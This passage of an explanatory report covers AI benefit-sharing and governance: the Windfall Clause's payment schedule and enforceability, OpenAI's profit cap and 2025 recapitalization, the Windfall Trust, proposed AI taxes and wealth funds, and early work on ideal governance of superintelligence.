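*The Windfall Clause*, which O'Keefe wrote with Carrick Flynn and others, proposes that AI firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits. A little over two years earlier, Flynn had told most people that concrete AI policy would have to wait. A reader of *FHI Report*, the forum post that presented the proposal to effective altruists, pointed out that Bostrom had already mentioned the idea in *Superintelligence*. *The Windfall Clause* added a payment schedule, a legal analysis and some sketches of who might distribute the money.

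O'Keefe and colleagues worried about a future in which AI can do nearly all human work and one or a few firms own it. Many people might then be unable to earn a living, even if they retrained, while the gains went to shareholders, who would also acquire a great deal of political power. They thought this future unlikely but not implausible.

### Why sign early?

The promise has to be in force before any firm has a serious prospect of earning a windfall, because that is when it costs least. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year under their schedule. They discount future payments by 10 per cent a year and allow for the 99 per cent chance of owing nothing, which brings the expected cost to about $649 million in 2010 dollars. That is about 60 per cent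 more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year.

The expected cost depends heavily on how likely the profits are and when they would start. By the same formula, a firm with a 10 per cent chance of those profits starting in ten years would face an expected cost of about $170 billion. A board might accept the earlier, smaller cost for the good publicity, but it would surely hesitate over this one. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive for this reason.

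### The payment schedule

A firm's payment depends on its annual profit before income tax, measured as a share of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the part of the profit within its bracket. The dollar figures below assume a GWP of $110 trillion.

| Profits as a share of GWP | Rate on this slice | The slice in dollars | Most the firm can owe on it |
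|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | up to $110 billion | nothing |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | $9.9 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | $1.98 trillion |
| above 10% | 50% | above $11 trillion | half of the excess |

A firm with profits of 2 per cent of GWP, or $2.2 trillion, would owe nothing on the first $110 billion, $9.9 billion on the next $990 billion, and $220 billion on the remaining $1.1 trillion. The total would be $229.9 billion, about 10 per cent of its profits.

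O'Keefe and colleagues tied the brackets to GWP because a profit that looks enormous today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. They wanted total payments to rise smoothly, so that a firm would always keep more by earning more. They included the 1 per cent bracket partly so that firms and charities could practise while the sums were small, and partly because a firm that had already been paying would find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. They stressed that the numbers were only illustrative.

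O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm already above the lowest threshold, with profits of more than 0.1 per cent of GWP. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, was at about 0.06 per cent. Crossing the lowest threshold therefore wouldn't show that transformative AI had arrived, since a technology company of Apple's size could do it if its profits grew by two-thirds relative to the world economy. This does little harm, because the 1 per cent of profits owed at that level is roughly what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. The threshold that matters is 1 per cent of GWP, or $1.1 trillion in the example, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had reached it.

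### What is in it for the firm?

A company that signs a windfall clause might win over customers and attract researchers who care about the social effects of their work. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than firms with a poor one. They also expected signing to lower the risk that governments would tax the company heavily or seize its assets, especially abroad, where people would otherwise get little from its success.

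This last motive has a precedent. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, earned so much from selling uranium for the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

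Directors have to act in their company's interests, which may limit their power to commit it to giving away very large sums. O'Keefe and colleagues looked mainly at the law in Delaware, where a large share of big American corporations are incorporated. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' business judgment, but they expect donations to be "reasonable". They treat the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10 per cent of taxable income, as a helpful guide. A windfall clause would require a firm with very large windfall profits to give more than that.

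*The Windfall Clause* argues that a court should judge a company's promise to share windfall profits by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. It compares the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, in a year when investors had valued the whole company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but nobody knew in 2005 that they would be worth so much. The comparison seems sound for a firm with a remote chance of a windfall but gets weaker as that chance grows, which is another reason to sign early. A shareholder who objected would probably have three years from the signing to sue.

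### Who would get the money?

O'Keefe and colleagues left this question mostly open. They wanted the money to do as much good as possible, on terms firms would agree to. They also wanted its managers to be accountable for their spending and accepted by the public as legitimate. The three sketches they offer show that these aims can conflict.

In the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts in fields such as public health and economics would make grants to the most cost-effective projects they could find. Colleagues could veto a suspicious grant, and no manager could approve one that mainly helped their own country. In the AI for Good Fund, specialist teams would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. The Windfall Trust is the most democratic of the three, because every living person would be an equal beneficiary.

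But equal shares would be small. If about eight billion people divided the $229.9 billion in the example, each would get less than $30 a year. Even a firm earning 10 per cent of GWP would owe only about $250 a person. The total could pay for many malaria programmes, but one person's share would not replace anybody's wages in a rich country. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that the clause could work as a kind of "unemployability insurance". At these rates it could work that way only if the money went to a small part of the world's population, or if AI had made the world economy far larger.

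### Could the clause also make AI safer?

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the windfall clause to spread wealth. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether it would also make firms less inclined to cut corners on safety. They added the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which the fastest firm wins but safety precautions slow firms down.

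Each firm in the model has a safety level from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival. At 0, a firm is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as the disaster. When the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. A narrower lead or greater enmity therefore makes disaster more likely.

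The clause adds the share of the prize that the winner has pledged, τ, and the firms' dislike of the donation, *d*. If *d* is 0, a firm values the donation as much as money in its own pocket, and if *d* is 1, it considers the donation as bad as disaster. The leader then behaves as though enmity were only

*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

Enmity shrinks because the losers also value what the donation does, so they have less to fear from losing.

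With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, safety without a clause is 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well, with *d* = 0.2, effective enmity drops to about 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72. The winner gives away half the prize, but its expected payoff still rises from 0.40 to 0.65 because disaster is much less likely. The loser's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.47.

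Bova and colleagues found that, with two firms and moderate danger, firms gain even from pledging the whole prize, provided *d* is no more than about 0.4. No firm can then get ahead by winning, so none skimps on safety. Firms will tolerate a less attractive use of the money when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors or they are more hostile to each other. In some very dangerous races, a firm would sign even if it would rather see a rival win than see the donation made, because signing gives it a much better chance of avoiding disaster.

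Bova and colleagues' least convincing conclusion is that firms rarely want to leave once they know who is ahead. If the leader is far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway, the clause costs it money and gives it nothing, as they acknowledge. In their standard example, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the leader is that far ahead in about 56 per cent of races. A leader who had pledged the whole prize would therefore usually want to leave, even though the losers would want to hold it to the deal. Bova and colleagues do show that when a leader is not yet fully safe, the firms can often agree on a smaller pledge that suits all of them. That is a good reason to allow renegotiation, but it doesn't make the original pledge credible.

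The model also assumes that there is a single winner, that the winner pays what it pledged, that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. In the model, only large pledges improve safety much. If the firms in the example pledged about 10 per cent, which is what a firm earning 2 per cent of GWP would owe under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, safety would rise only from 0.40 to 0.44.

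### Would the winner pay?

In a critique written in 2020 and later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted that the clause would bind a company that wanted to escape it. The drafters have to write the contract now, on a modest budget, and it has to withstand a future company with trillions of dollars to gain from finding a loophole. Leike imagined a firm with $11 trillion in annual profits, which he thought could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on getting out. If the drafters had spent $10 million, the firm could outspend them by a million to one. He looked for precedents and found nothing close to that ratio. It was below a thousand to one even in the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two activists who mostly defended themselves.

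Leike said he had made up the numbers, and they are too high for this schedule. With a GWP of $110 trillion, a firm earning $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion, and it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. At that limit, it would still outspend the drafters by 200,000 to one. A commenter replied that extra lawyers eventually stop helping, since a case also depends on the judge and the evidence. That is true of a trial, but a company with that much money could also lobby to change the law or hire away the other side's experts.

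O'Keefe and colleagues addressed the obvious ways a firm might try to avoid paying. It might move profits to a subsidiary, as multinationals do to avoid tax, so the contract should bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits, wherever it earns them. Paying the money out as dividends first would be illegal, because a company must allow for its debts before it pays shareholders. Selling the AI to a firm that hadn't signed wouldn't help, because the sale price would count as profit.

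*New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* set out a plan by Bridge, a law student, to check such answers against the law of seven jurisdictions, including England, India and Singapore. He shelved the project in 2023, but he had already identified a serious difficulty in English law in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, and he thought it might extend to other common-law countries.

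A windfall clause may be hard to enforce if a firm breaks its promise before the windfall arrives. Suppose a large shareholder privately believes that one division has an 80 per cent chance of producing windfall-generating AI. He has the firm sell the division to a company not bound by the clause, in return for shares that go to the firm's shareholders. The charity that was due to receive the windfall could sue, but it would have to persuade a judge that a single division was about to earn more than 1 per cent of the world's output. English courts ignore losses that they regard as "remote speculation", so the damages might be tiny. A court also would not undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith. It could therefore be cheaper to break the contract than to keep it.

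Bridge suggested letting a panel of experts set the damages, or having the firm pay in a special class of shares, since English courts are more willing to enforce a promise to hand over something unique. He doubted that either measure would stop a determined and well-advised firm, which would also push for sceptics on the panel. He left out the damage to the firm's reputation, and he agreed that a court would be less sceptical once the profits were in the accounts. The danger is therefore greatest in the years just before a windfall, when insiders can foresee profits that a court would still doubt.

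By the time a firm earns windfall profits, the law may be weaker. O'Keefe and colleagues admitted that such a firm would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten officials. They suggested giving the charities a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. They conceded that no contract could protect the rule of law by itself.

### Investors and rivals

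The most detailed economic criticism came from Larks, a former equity analyst, in a comment on the post *FHI Report*. Larks argued that a levy on profits discourages investment and so leaves everybody poorer in the long run. A project that returns 20 per cent before tax is attractive, but after a 25 per cent corporate tax and a 50 per cent windfall payment it returns only 5 per cent, and most firms would drop it. However, the 50 per cent rate applies only to profits above a tenth of world output. In the bracket below, the same project would return 11 per cent. The post's author agreed that the clause would discourage some innovation and that the report had not dealt properly with the economic literature, but thought the benefits probably outweighed this harm.

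Investors might also prefer a rival that hadn't signed, which would put the most public-spirited firms at a disadvantage. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed paying in shares rather than cash. Larks replied that a firm can easily convert between the two by buying back shares or issuing new ones. If new investors' shares were exempt, a start-up could keep issuing them until the clause covered about 1 per cent of the company.

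The problem would disappear if every competitor signed, as Bova and colleagues assume. Another commenter similarly proposed that each firm sign on condition that the others did, which would insure shareholders against a rival's victory. The post's author feared that this might break antitrust law.

### Why not just tax the windfall?

O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that taxes have more democratic legitimacy than a private contract and that states are better at making companies pay. They defended the clause mainly on practical grounds. A few firms might agree to it now, while a global tax on AI profits was unrealistic, and a firm that had already earned a windfall could spend some of it lobbying against a tax. A national tax would also mostly benefit citizens of the firm's home country, probably a rich one, whereas money paid under the clause could go anywhere.

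Larks noticed a tension in this defence, because O'Keefe and colleagues told firms that signing might protect them from higher taxes, but told everyone else that the clause was no substitute for taxation. The post's author replied that the clause could not legally stop a government from taxing a windfall, but might make it less likely to try. These claims are consistent, but a government might hold back from taxing a firm that then escapes its promise, leaving the public with neither the tax nor the promised payment. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggested that a well-designed global tax should replace the clause if one ever existed, with an independent body to decide whether a given tax was good enough.

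## What became of windfall sharing after 2021?

No AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause by December 2026. One obstacle was that the contract still needed work. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* ends with a list of open legal questions, including whether English judges would strike out as a penalty a term needed to secure adequate damages. But a firm that wanted to sign could have paid lawyers to look into these questions, and none seems to have tried. The nearest thing to a windfall clause at a leading developer was OpenAI's profit cap, which predated the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues by a few months.

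### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and everything beyond it belonged to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, the limit was 100 times their investment.

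OpenAI negotiated a separate profit cap with each investor in advance and expected later investors to accept lower caps. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investments. The post also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. If those increases compound, a cap would double in just under four years, and an investment that grows by less than 20 per cent a year would never reach it.

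A windfall clause depends on a firm's profits as a share of world output, but the cap depended on each investor's return, so it could take effect much earlier. In October 2025 OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. Ignoring dilution from later share issues, anyone who had invested at a valuation below $5 billion would have made more than 100 times their money on paper. OpenAI was still making losses, so it would have owed nothing under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule.

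OpenAI's 2019 structure had some protection against self-interest. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold stakes in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on payouts to investors and employees. But OpenAI warned that it might update the arrangement as the world changed.

### What replaced the cap

In a letter OpenAI published in May 2025, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. OpenAI would give everyone ordinary stock instead. Competition does make a windfall for any one company less likely, but if the cap had applied only to an unlikely windfall, keeping it would have cost investors very little. They had more reason to want it removed because it could limit their returns even if OpenAI's profits fell far short of a windfall.

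OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft got roughly 27 per cent, which Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 per cent. The foundation also has a warrant that gives it "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, with the amount increasing with the price.

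Whether the foundation is better off under the new arrangement depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps limited investors and employees to a combined $1 trillion, with the rest going to the foundation. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the foundation would have received nothing under the old arrangement, while its current 26 per cent stake would be worth $260 billion. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion, while its stake would be worth $1.3 trillion, not counting any shares from the warrant. In this simple model, the old arrangement is better for the foundation once the company is worth more than about 1.35 times the total of the caps. Neither that total nor the size of the warrant is public, so outsiders can't calculate the actual threshold. But the foundation probably gave up part of its claim on an extreme windfall in exchange for a much larger share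 of the company's value if it is only ordinarily successful.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presented this as an advantage, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives.

Charity law gave public officials a say in OpenAI's recapitalization. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the final terms, the nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model.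 Attorney General Kathy Jennings also hired a financial adviser to check that the nonprofit was treated fairly. However, none of the commitments in her announcement sets a minimum share of profits for the public.

Jan Leike had worried that a rich company would escape a windfall clause in court. OpenAI instead negotiated a replacement with the officials responsible, while it was still losing money and the windfall was only a possibility.

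The foundation plans to start with grants rather than payments to people who lose their jobs. Taylor announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI's risks. By the end of 2025 the foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, though it had held the new shares for only two months.

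Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged 80 per cent of their personal equity to philanthropy. Their combined shares could be worth up to $200 billion when the company goes public, which would make the pledges worth up to $160 billion. The pledges don't cover the shares of Anthropic's other investors.

### Benefit sharing between countries

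Researchers continued to work on benefit sharing after attention moved to frontier regulation, partly by proposing it as a task for international bodies. Lewis Ho and colleagues, including Dafoe, published *International Institutions for Advanced AI* in July 2023, the same month as *Frontier AI Regulation*. They described four possible bodies: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a joint project for safety research, and a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to widen access to cutting-edge AI. The collaborative is closest to windfall sharing, but it would share technology rather than profits. That might help a clinic in a poor country a lot, but a call-centre worker who has lost her job to AI would still need an income. Unlike cash payments, wider access can also spread dangerous capabilities.

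In 2025 GovAI returned to the subject with *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, which discusses sharing money as one option alongside computing power and access to AI systems. Like the work by Ho and colleagues, it is research for governments to consider and does not require anyone to pay.

The Windfall Trust stayed closer to the original idea. O'Keefe and colleagues had used that name for one possible distributor of the money, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, began working out how to build it. The institute imagined a fund that belongs to all of humanity, with a share for everyone born on Earth, starting with a small part of the wealth that AI generates. In *Windfall Trust*, a recorded talk, Yelizarova proposed paying the poorest people first, so that the trust would gradually raise the lowest income in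 the world.

A windfall payment of $229.9 billion would be more useful if it went to the poorest people first. Shared equally among everyone, it would give each person less than $30. If the trust paid only the poorest tenth of the world's population, each of them would get nearly $290 a year. That matters a great deal to somebody living on a few dollars a day, but workers in rich countries would get nothing, so the trust would reduce poverty rather than insure most workers against AI.

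The trust's early plans were modest. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* puts the cost at around $100,000 if lawyers work for free, with a prototype after a year and a more sophisticated version after more than five. The first milestones were a paper and a legal entity that could direct donations. The trust has since published Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution*, about a global dividend system, and helped with the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, which surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries about the economic future they want from AI. No AI firm appears to have promised the trust a share of future profits.

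### Public wealth funds

By 2026, American politicians and AI companies were discussing a national version of windfall sharing. In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. It offered the fund as an idea for others to test, and in August its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects. Futurism objected that OpenAI was passing over programmes such as unemployment insurance, which governments already know how to run. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* leaves the options more open and lists windfall mechanisms among the proposals worth studying. It suggests that tax rates or dividends could adjust automatically if, say, profits became very concentrated or workers' share of income fell.

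The most detailed plan came from Senator Bernie Sanders in June. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) describes a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Companies would pay the tax in shares, into a fund that Sanders expects to be worth nearly $7 trillion. An annual dividend of 5 per cent of the fund would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and try to block decisions that harm the public.

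Such a tax doesn't require a company to have any cash. A company with 100 shares could issue 100 new ones to the fund, leaving its existing owners with half the company. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends payment in kind by citing a 1929 Supreme Court case that allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells and use them to restore the oyster beds. The precedent supports collecting a tax in something other than money, but it gives much less support to Congress taking half of a company and using the votes to influence how it is run. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in August that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer under the Constitution.

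The bill has virtually no chance of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. But President Trump has also talked about the government owning part of AI companies, and his officials disagree about what to do with the shares. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wants to use them to fund children's "Trump accounts", while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wants to set up a sovereign wealth fund. The administration had published no details of its talks with the industry by July.

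### Taxes on AI

One attraction of taking shares in AI developers is that a tax on profits would currently raise nothing from some of the most important ones. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. His alternatives include taxes on revenue, chips, the electricity data centres use, and tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes). He also lists a windfall profits tax and public ownership.

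Ramzanali worries mainly about the tax base. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so if AI shifts income from wages to capital, the economy could grow while government revenue shrinks. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) also conclude that most of the tax burden will have to move away from labour. They want governments to distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses invest in to produce other things, and they think it may eventually be desirable to tax the resources that AGI systems accumulate. They treat windfall sharing as part of the larger problem of how to fund a state when few people earn wages.

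The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that a tax can't easily slow AI down and also raise a lot of money, since a tax that discourages people from using AI leaves less to tax. Taxing the computing power used for training discourages better models, and taxing tokens makes useful and wasteful work equally expensive. A tax on a true windfall avoids this problem because it doesn't discourage the use of AI. This partly answers Larks's objection that the windfall clause would deter investment, but only if investors don't expect the profits. People who buy shares in an AI company at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion are presumably counting on very large profits, and a tax on those profits would make them pay less for the shares or not buy at all.

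Other politicians have left the details open. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a levy on AI firms to support displaced workers, and Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an industry-funded "AI Horizon Fund". The Tax Foundation notes that Kelly doesn't specify a tax but suggests options including one on profits or revenues. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, suggested taxing the economic value that AI creates. Minfin's *Новые налоги для цифровых платформ и состоятельных резидентов* (2026) reports that the economy ministry opposed him, that Chancellor Friedrich Merz was sceptical, and that nobody had set a rate or a starting date.

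### What governments and charities are paying for now

None of these proposals for new funds or taxes on AI profits appears to have become law by early December 2026. Some American states are nonetheless collecting far more money because of AI, mostly through taxes they already had. *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 2026) cites an analysis by Republican fiscal staff in California's Senate, who found that the state's expected tax revenue over three years had risen by $53 billion, largely because of capital gains from AI. California still expects deficits, and a fall in share prices could erase much of the increase. Minnesota also made a small change to its law in July 2025, ending a sales tax exemption for electricity used by qualifying data centres.

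The Fund for Guaranteed Income, a charity, has started paying people directly on a very small scale. Its "AI Dividend", launched in March 2026, gives workers who have lost their jobs to AI $1,000 a month for a year, without conditions, according to AI Coachella Valley's *First AI-Specific Cash Assistance Program Launches as UBI Debate Accelerates* (2026). The charity planned to begin with 25 to 50 people and had $300,000 in initial funding, enough for 25. It has asked Anthropic and other AI companies to contribute.

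### How the new arrangements differ from the clause

| Arrangement | Who pays | When payment starts | Who receives it | Whether it binds anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI firms that sign | When profits pass 0.1% of world output; large sums only above 1% | Undecided, but people worldwide | It would by contract, but apparently nobody has signed |
| OpenAI's cap, 2019–2025 | Investors and employees, from returns above their caps | When a return reaches its cap | OpenAI's nonprofit | It did until OpenAI replaced it |
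| OpenAI Foundation's stake, 2025 | OpenAI's other shareholders, who own less of the company | Already; more shares possible after 15 years | Causes the foundation chooses | The foundation owns the shares and decides how to spend the money |
| Windfall Trust | Donors, and AI firms if they agree | When someone funds it | Everyone, poorest first | No |
| Sanders's bill | Owners of AI companies | At $200 million in annual AI sales | Americans | Only if it passes |
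| Wildberger's tax | Undecided | Undecided | The German state | No |
| Existing state taxes | Companies, investors and employees | Already | State budgets | Yes |

The political proposals would mostly pay the citizens of countries that already have large AI companies. O'Keefe and colleagues expected the same of national taxes. Sanders's dividend, for example, would pay nothing to a farmer in Malawi.

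It would also be much harder to persuade a board to adopt a windfall clause today. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If its directors thought the company had a 10 per cent chance of a windfall starting in ten years, the clause's expected cost would be about $170 billion, more than a sixth of that valuation.

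## Why did research on ideal governance stay small, and who took it up again?

A windfall clause would determine where some of the money goes, but not who decides how people build or use advanced AI. Dafoe put that question in the third cluster of his agenda, ideal governance. There was never much research on it to set aside. Those who later returned to it were mostly philosophers who had been close to the field from the start, and they proposed designs for a company and for a treaty organisation.

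### The cluster in Dafoe's agenda

Dafoe gave ideal governance four of the agenda's roughly fifty pages, compared with fourteen for AI politics. He wrote that it was the "least developed" cluster, both in the agenda itself and among people working on AI governance.

Dafoe's section on ideal governance has three parts. Researchers working on *values and principles* would find out what publics, companies, governments and cultural groups want from AI, and which principles they could all accept. Those working on *institutions and mechanisms* would work out who should make which decisions, and by what voting rules. The third part, *positive visions*, is a single paragraph. In it, Dafoe asks for a simple and attractive picture of what cooperation could bring, because he thinks it foolish for countries to squabble over who gains most if that makes disaster more likely.

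The first of Dafoe's two reasons for starting early was that present and future problems overlap. An international AI coalition would need a constitutional commitment to the common good, a way to assure its members that it is well run, and a way to show outsiders that it is no threat. AI firms and governments already face smaller versions of these problems, so a good model for the future could help them now.

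Dafoe also suggested that people may accept a principle more easily while little depends on it. His example was a collective promise to redistribute wealth, which is easier to make before anyone knows who will be rich. The windfall clause applied this reasoning a year later.

He also warned the field not to work out good governance from scratch. Political scientists have long studied constitutions, and he wanted to learn from them and recruit them, but few had applied their work to AI. This is probably one reason the cluster stayed small, because the field recruited mainly among effective altruists and had few constitutional scholars to do the work.

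### Twelve things to want from a government of superintelligence

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote the most developed early work on ideal governance, the chapter *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which was GovAI's only new title on an older theme in 2020. They wrote a first version in 2016 under a different title and had reached version 4.3 by 2018. They assumed that superintelligent AI would arrive this century and asked what governments should then do differently.

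They didn't want to argue for one political philosophy, so they used what they called a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political position, and the arrow shows which way the special circumstances of superintelligence should shift the views of somebody who holds it. If *X* is the weight you give to economic equality today, and *Y* stands for those circumstances, then *f<sub>Y</sub>*(*X*) is the weight you should give it under them.

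The method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern, because if every ideology needed its own answer, *f* would just be a lookup table. Bostrom and colleagues also excluded changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, superintelligence might give each of two countries more reason to attack the other, but neither would want both to attack more.

They ended up with twelve desiderata, or desirable qualities, under four headings.

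| Heading | Desideratum | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence arrives eventually, and useful products reach people soon |
| | AI safety | Developers have affordable ways to make AI behave as intended, and use them |
| | Conditional stabilization | If only drastic measures can prevent a global catastrophe, somebody takes them in time |
| | Non-turbulence | Political systems keep order and adapt to rapid change |
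| Allocation | Universal benefit | Everyone who bears the risk gets a share of the gains |
| | Epsilon-magnanimity | Widely acceptable causes that need only a tiny share of resources get it |
| | Continuity | Institutions stay stable, and wealth and power do not shift or concentrate more than necessary |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | Nobody mistreats digital minds that can suffer |
| | Population policy | New minds do not arrive so fast that they cause mass poverty or swamp elections |
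| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers understand the technology and can question old assumptions |
| | Speed and decisiveness | Governments can act quickly, or slow AI down until they can keep up |
| | Adaptability | Laws and norms can change to fit new circumstances |

Mathematicians use "epsilon" for a very small quantity. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size in 2017, 5 per cent of output would give every person $40,000 a year. That growth would take about six doublings, or roughly two centuries at the past century's pace, but the economist Robin Hanson has argued that human-level machine intelligence could double the economy every year or even every month. In a world that rich, whether the richest state gives anything at all matters more than whether it gives 0.1 or 10 per cent of its income.

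The case for sharing AI's benefits with everyone doesn't depend on such wealth. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the risk that it destroys humanity. Bostrom and colleagues think fairness therefore entitles her to a share of the benefits.

Some of the desiderata would require people to rethink familiar rights. If digital minds could vote, a party could win elections by paying for more copies of its supporters. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or let parties buy votes this way. Consent could also lose its value if an AI system could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person's agreement might then count only if they had a qualified AI adviser.

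The hardest conflict is between security and autonomy, which Dafoe picked out in his agenda. Security covers AI safety and conditional stabilization, while autonomy covers freedom, continuity and national sovereignty. The world might need a singleton or intensive global surveillance to stop anyone from building a catastrophic technology. But a would-be dictator would badly want control of an agency able to shut down any AI project on Earth. Dafoe listed protections that countries already use, such as free elections, independent courts and federalism, and asked which arrangement would provide stability while infringing least on everything else.

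The vector field isn't enough to identify that arrangement. It gives a rough direction for each change, but not how much autonomy to give up for a certain amount of security. Bostrom and colleagues left concrete proposals to further research.

### Karnofsky's search for a literature

Holden Karnofsky looked for research on ideal governance in April 2022 and found little. In *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, he asked what system you should set up if you could start from scratch. Most of the existing work he knew of was about voting methods, which he thought covered only part of the subject.

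He asked because he had spoken with the heads of several organisations that found no ordinary structure satisfactory. His main example was a company whose AI might change the world. If such a company gives power to its shareholders, investors make decisions that affect everybody. A nonprofit board isn't clearly accountable to anyone, and a company without shareholder control may struggle to raise money. Founders who keep a controlling stake are close to dictators. Giving everyone in the world a vote would hardly suit a small start-up whose work few people understand.

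Karnofsky wished he could send these leaders to an expert who had read the whole literature. They were making small changes to common arrangements and hoping to improve them later, which gets harder as more people acquire a stake. He thought designers might avoid new ideas because choosing a system is a high-stakes, nearly one-time decision.

He wanted researchers to collect unusual designs, work out in theory when each would do well, and find out what had happened when companies, co-operatives or even group houses tried them. One design was sortition, or choosing people by lot. For example, a thousand randomly selected Americans might spend several months choosing the president. Under another design, a group with 20 per cent of the votes would control 20 per cent of the budget, whereas under majority rule it might control none of it.

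An investor who had served on the boards of companies and charities replied that firms mostly hadn't tried unusual structures because the law didn't allow them. He added that real institutions also develop through relationships and negotiation. A chair, for example, has one vote like every other director but far more influence. Karnofsky had already accepted that informal power can turn a structure into something quite different, though he thought written rules affect how people use that power.

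The legal objection seems too sweeping, since by then OpenAI had run a capped-profit company under a nonprofit for three years. The bargaining objection turned out to be more serious.

### What companies tried in 2023

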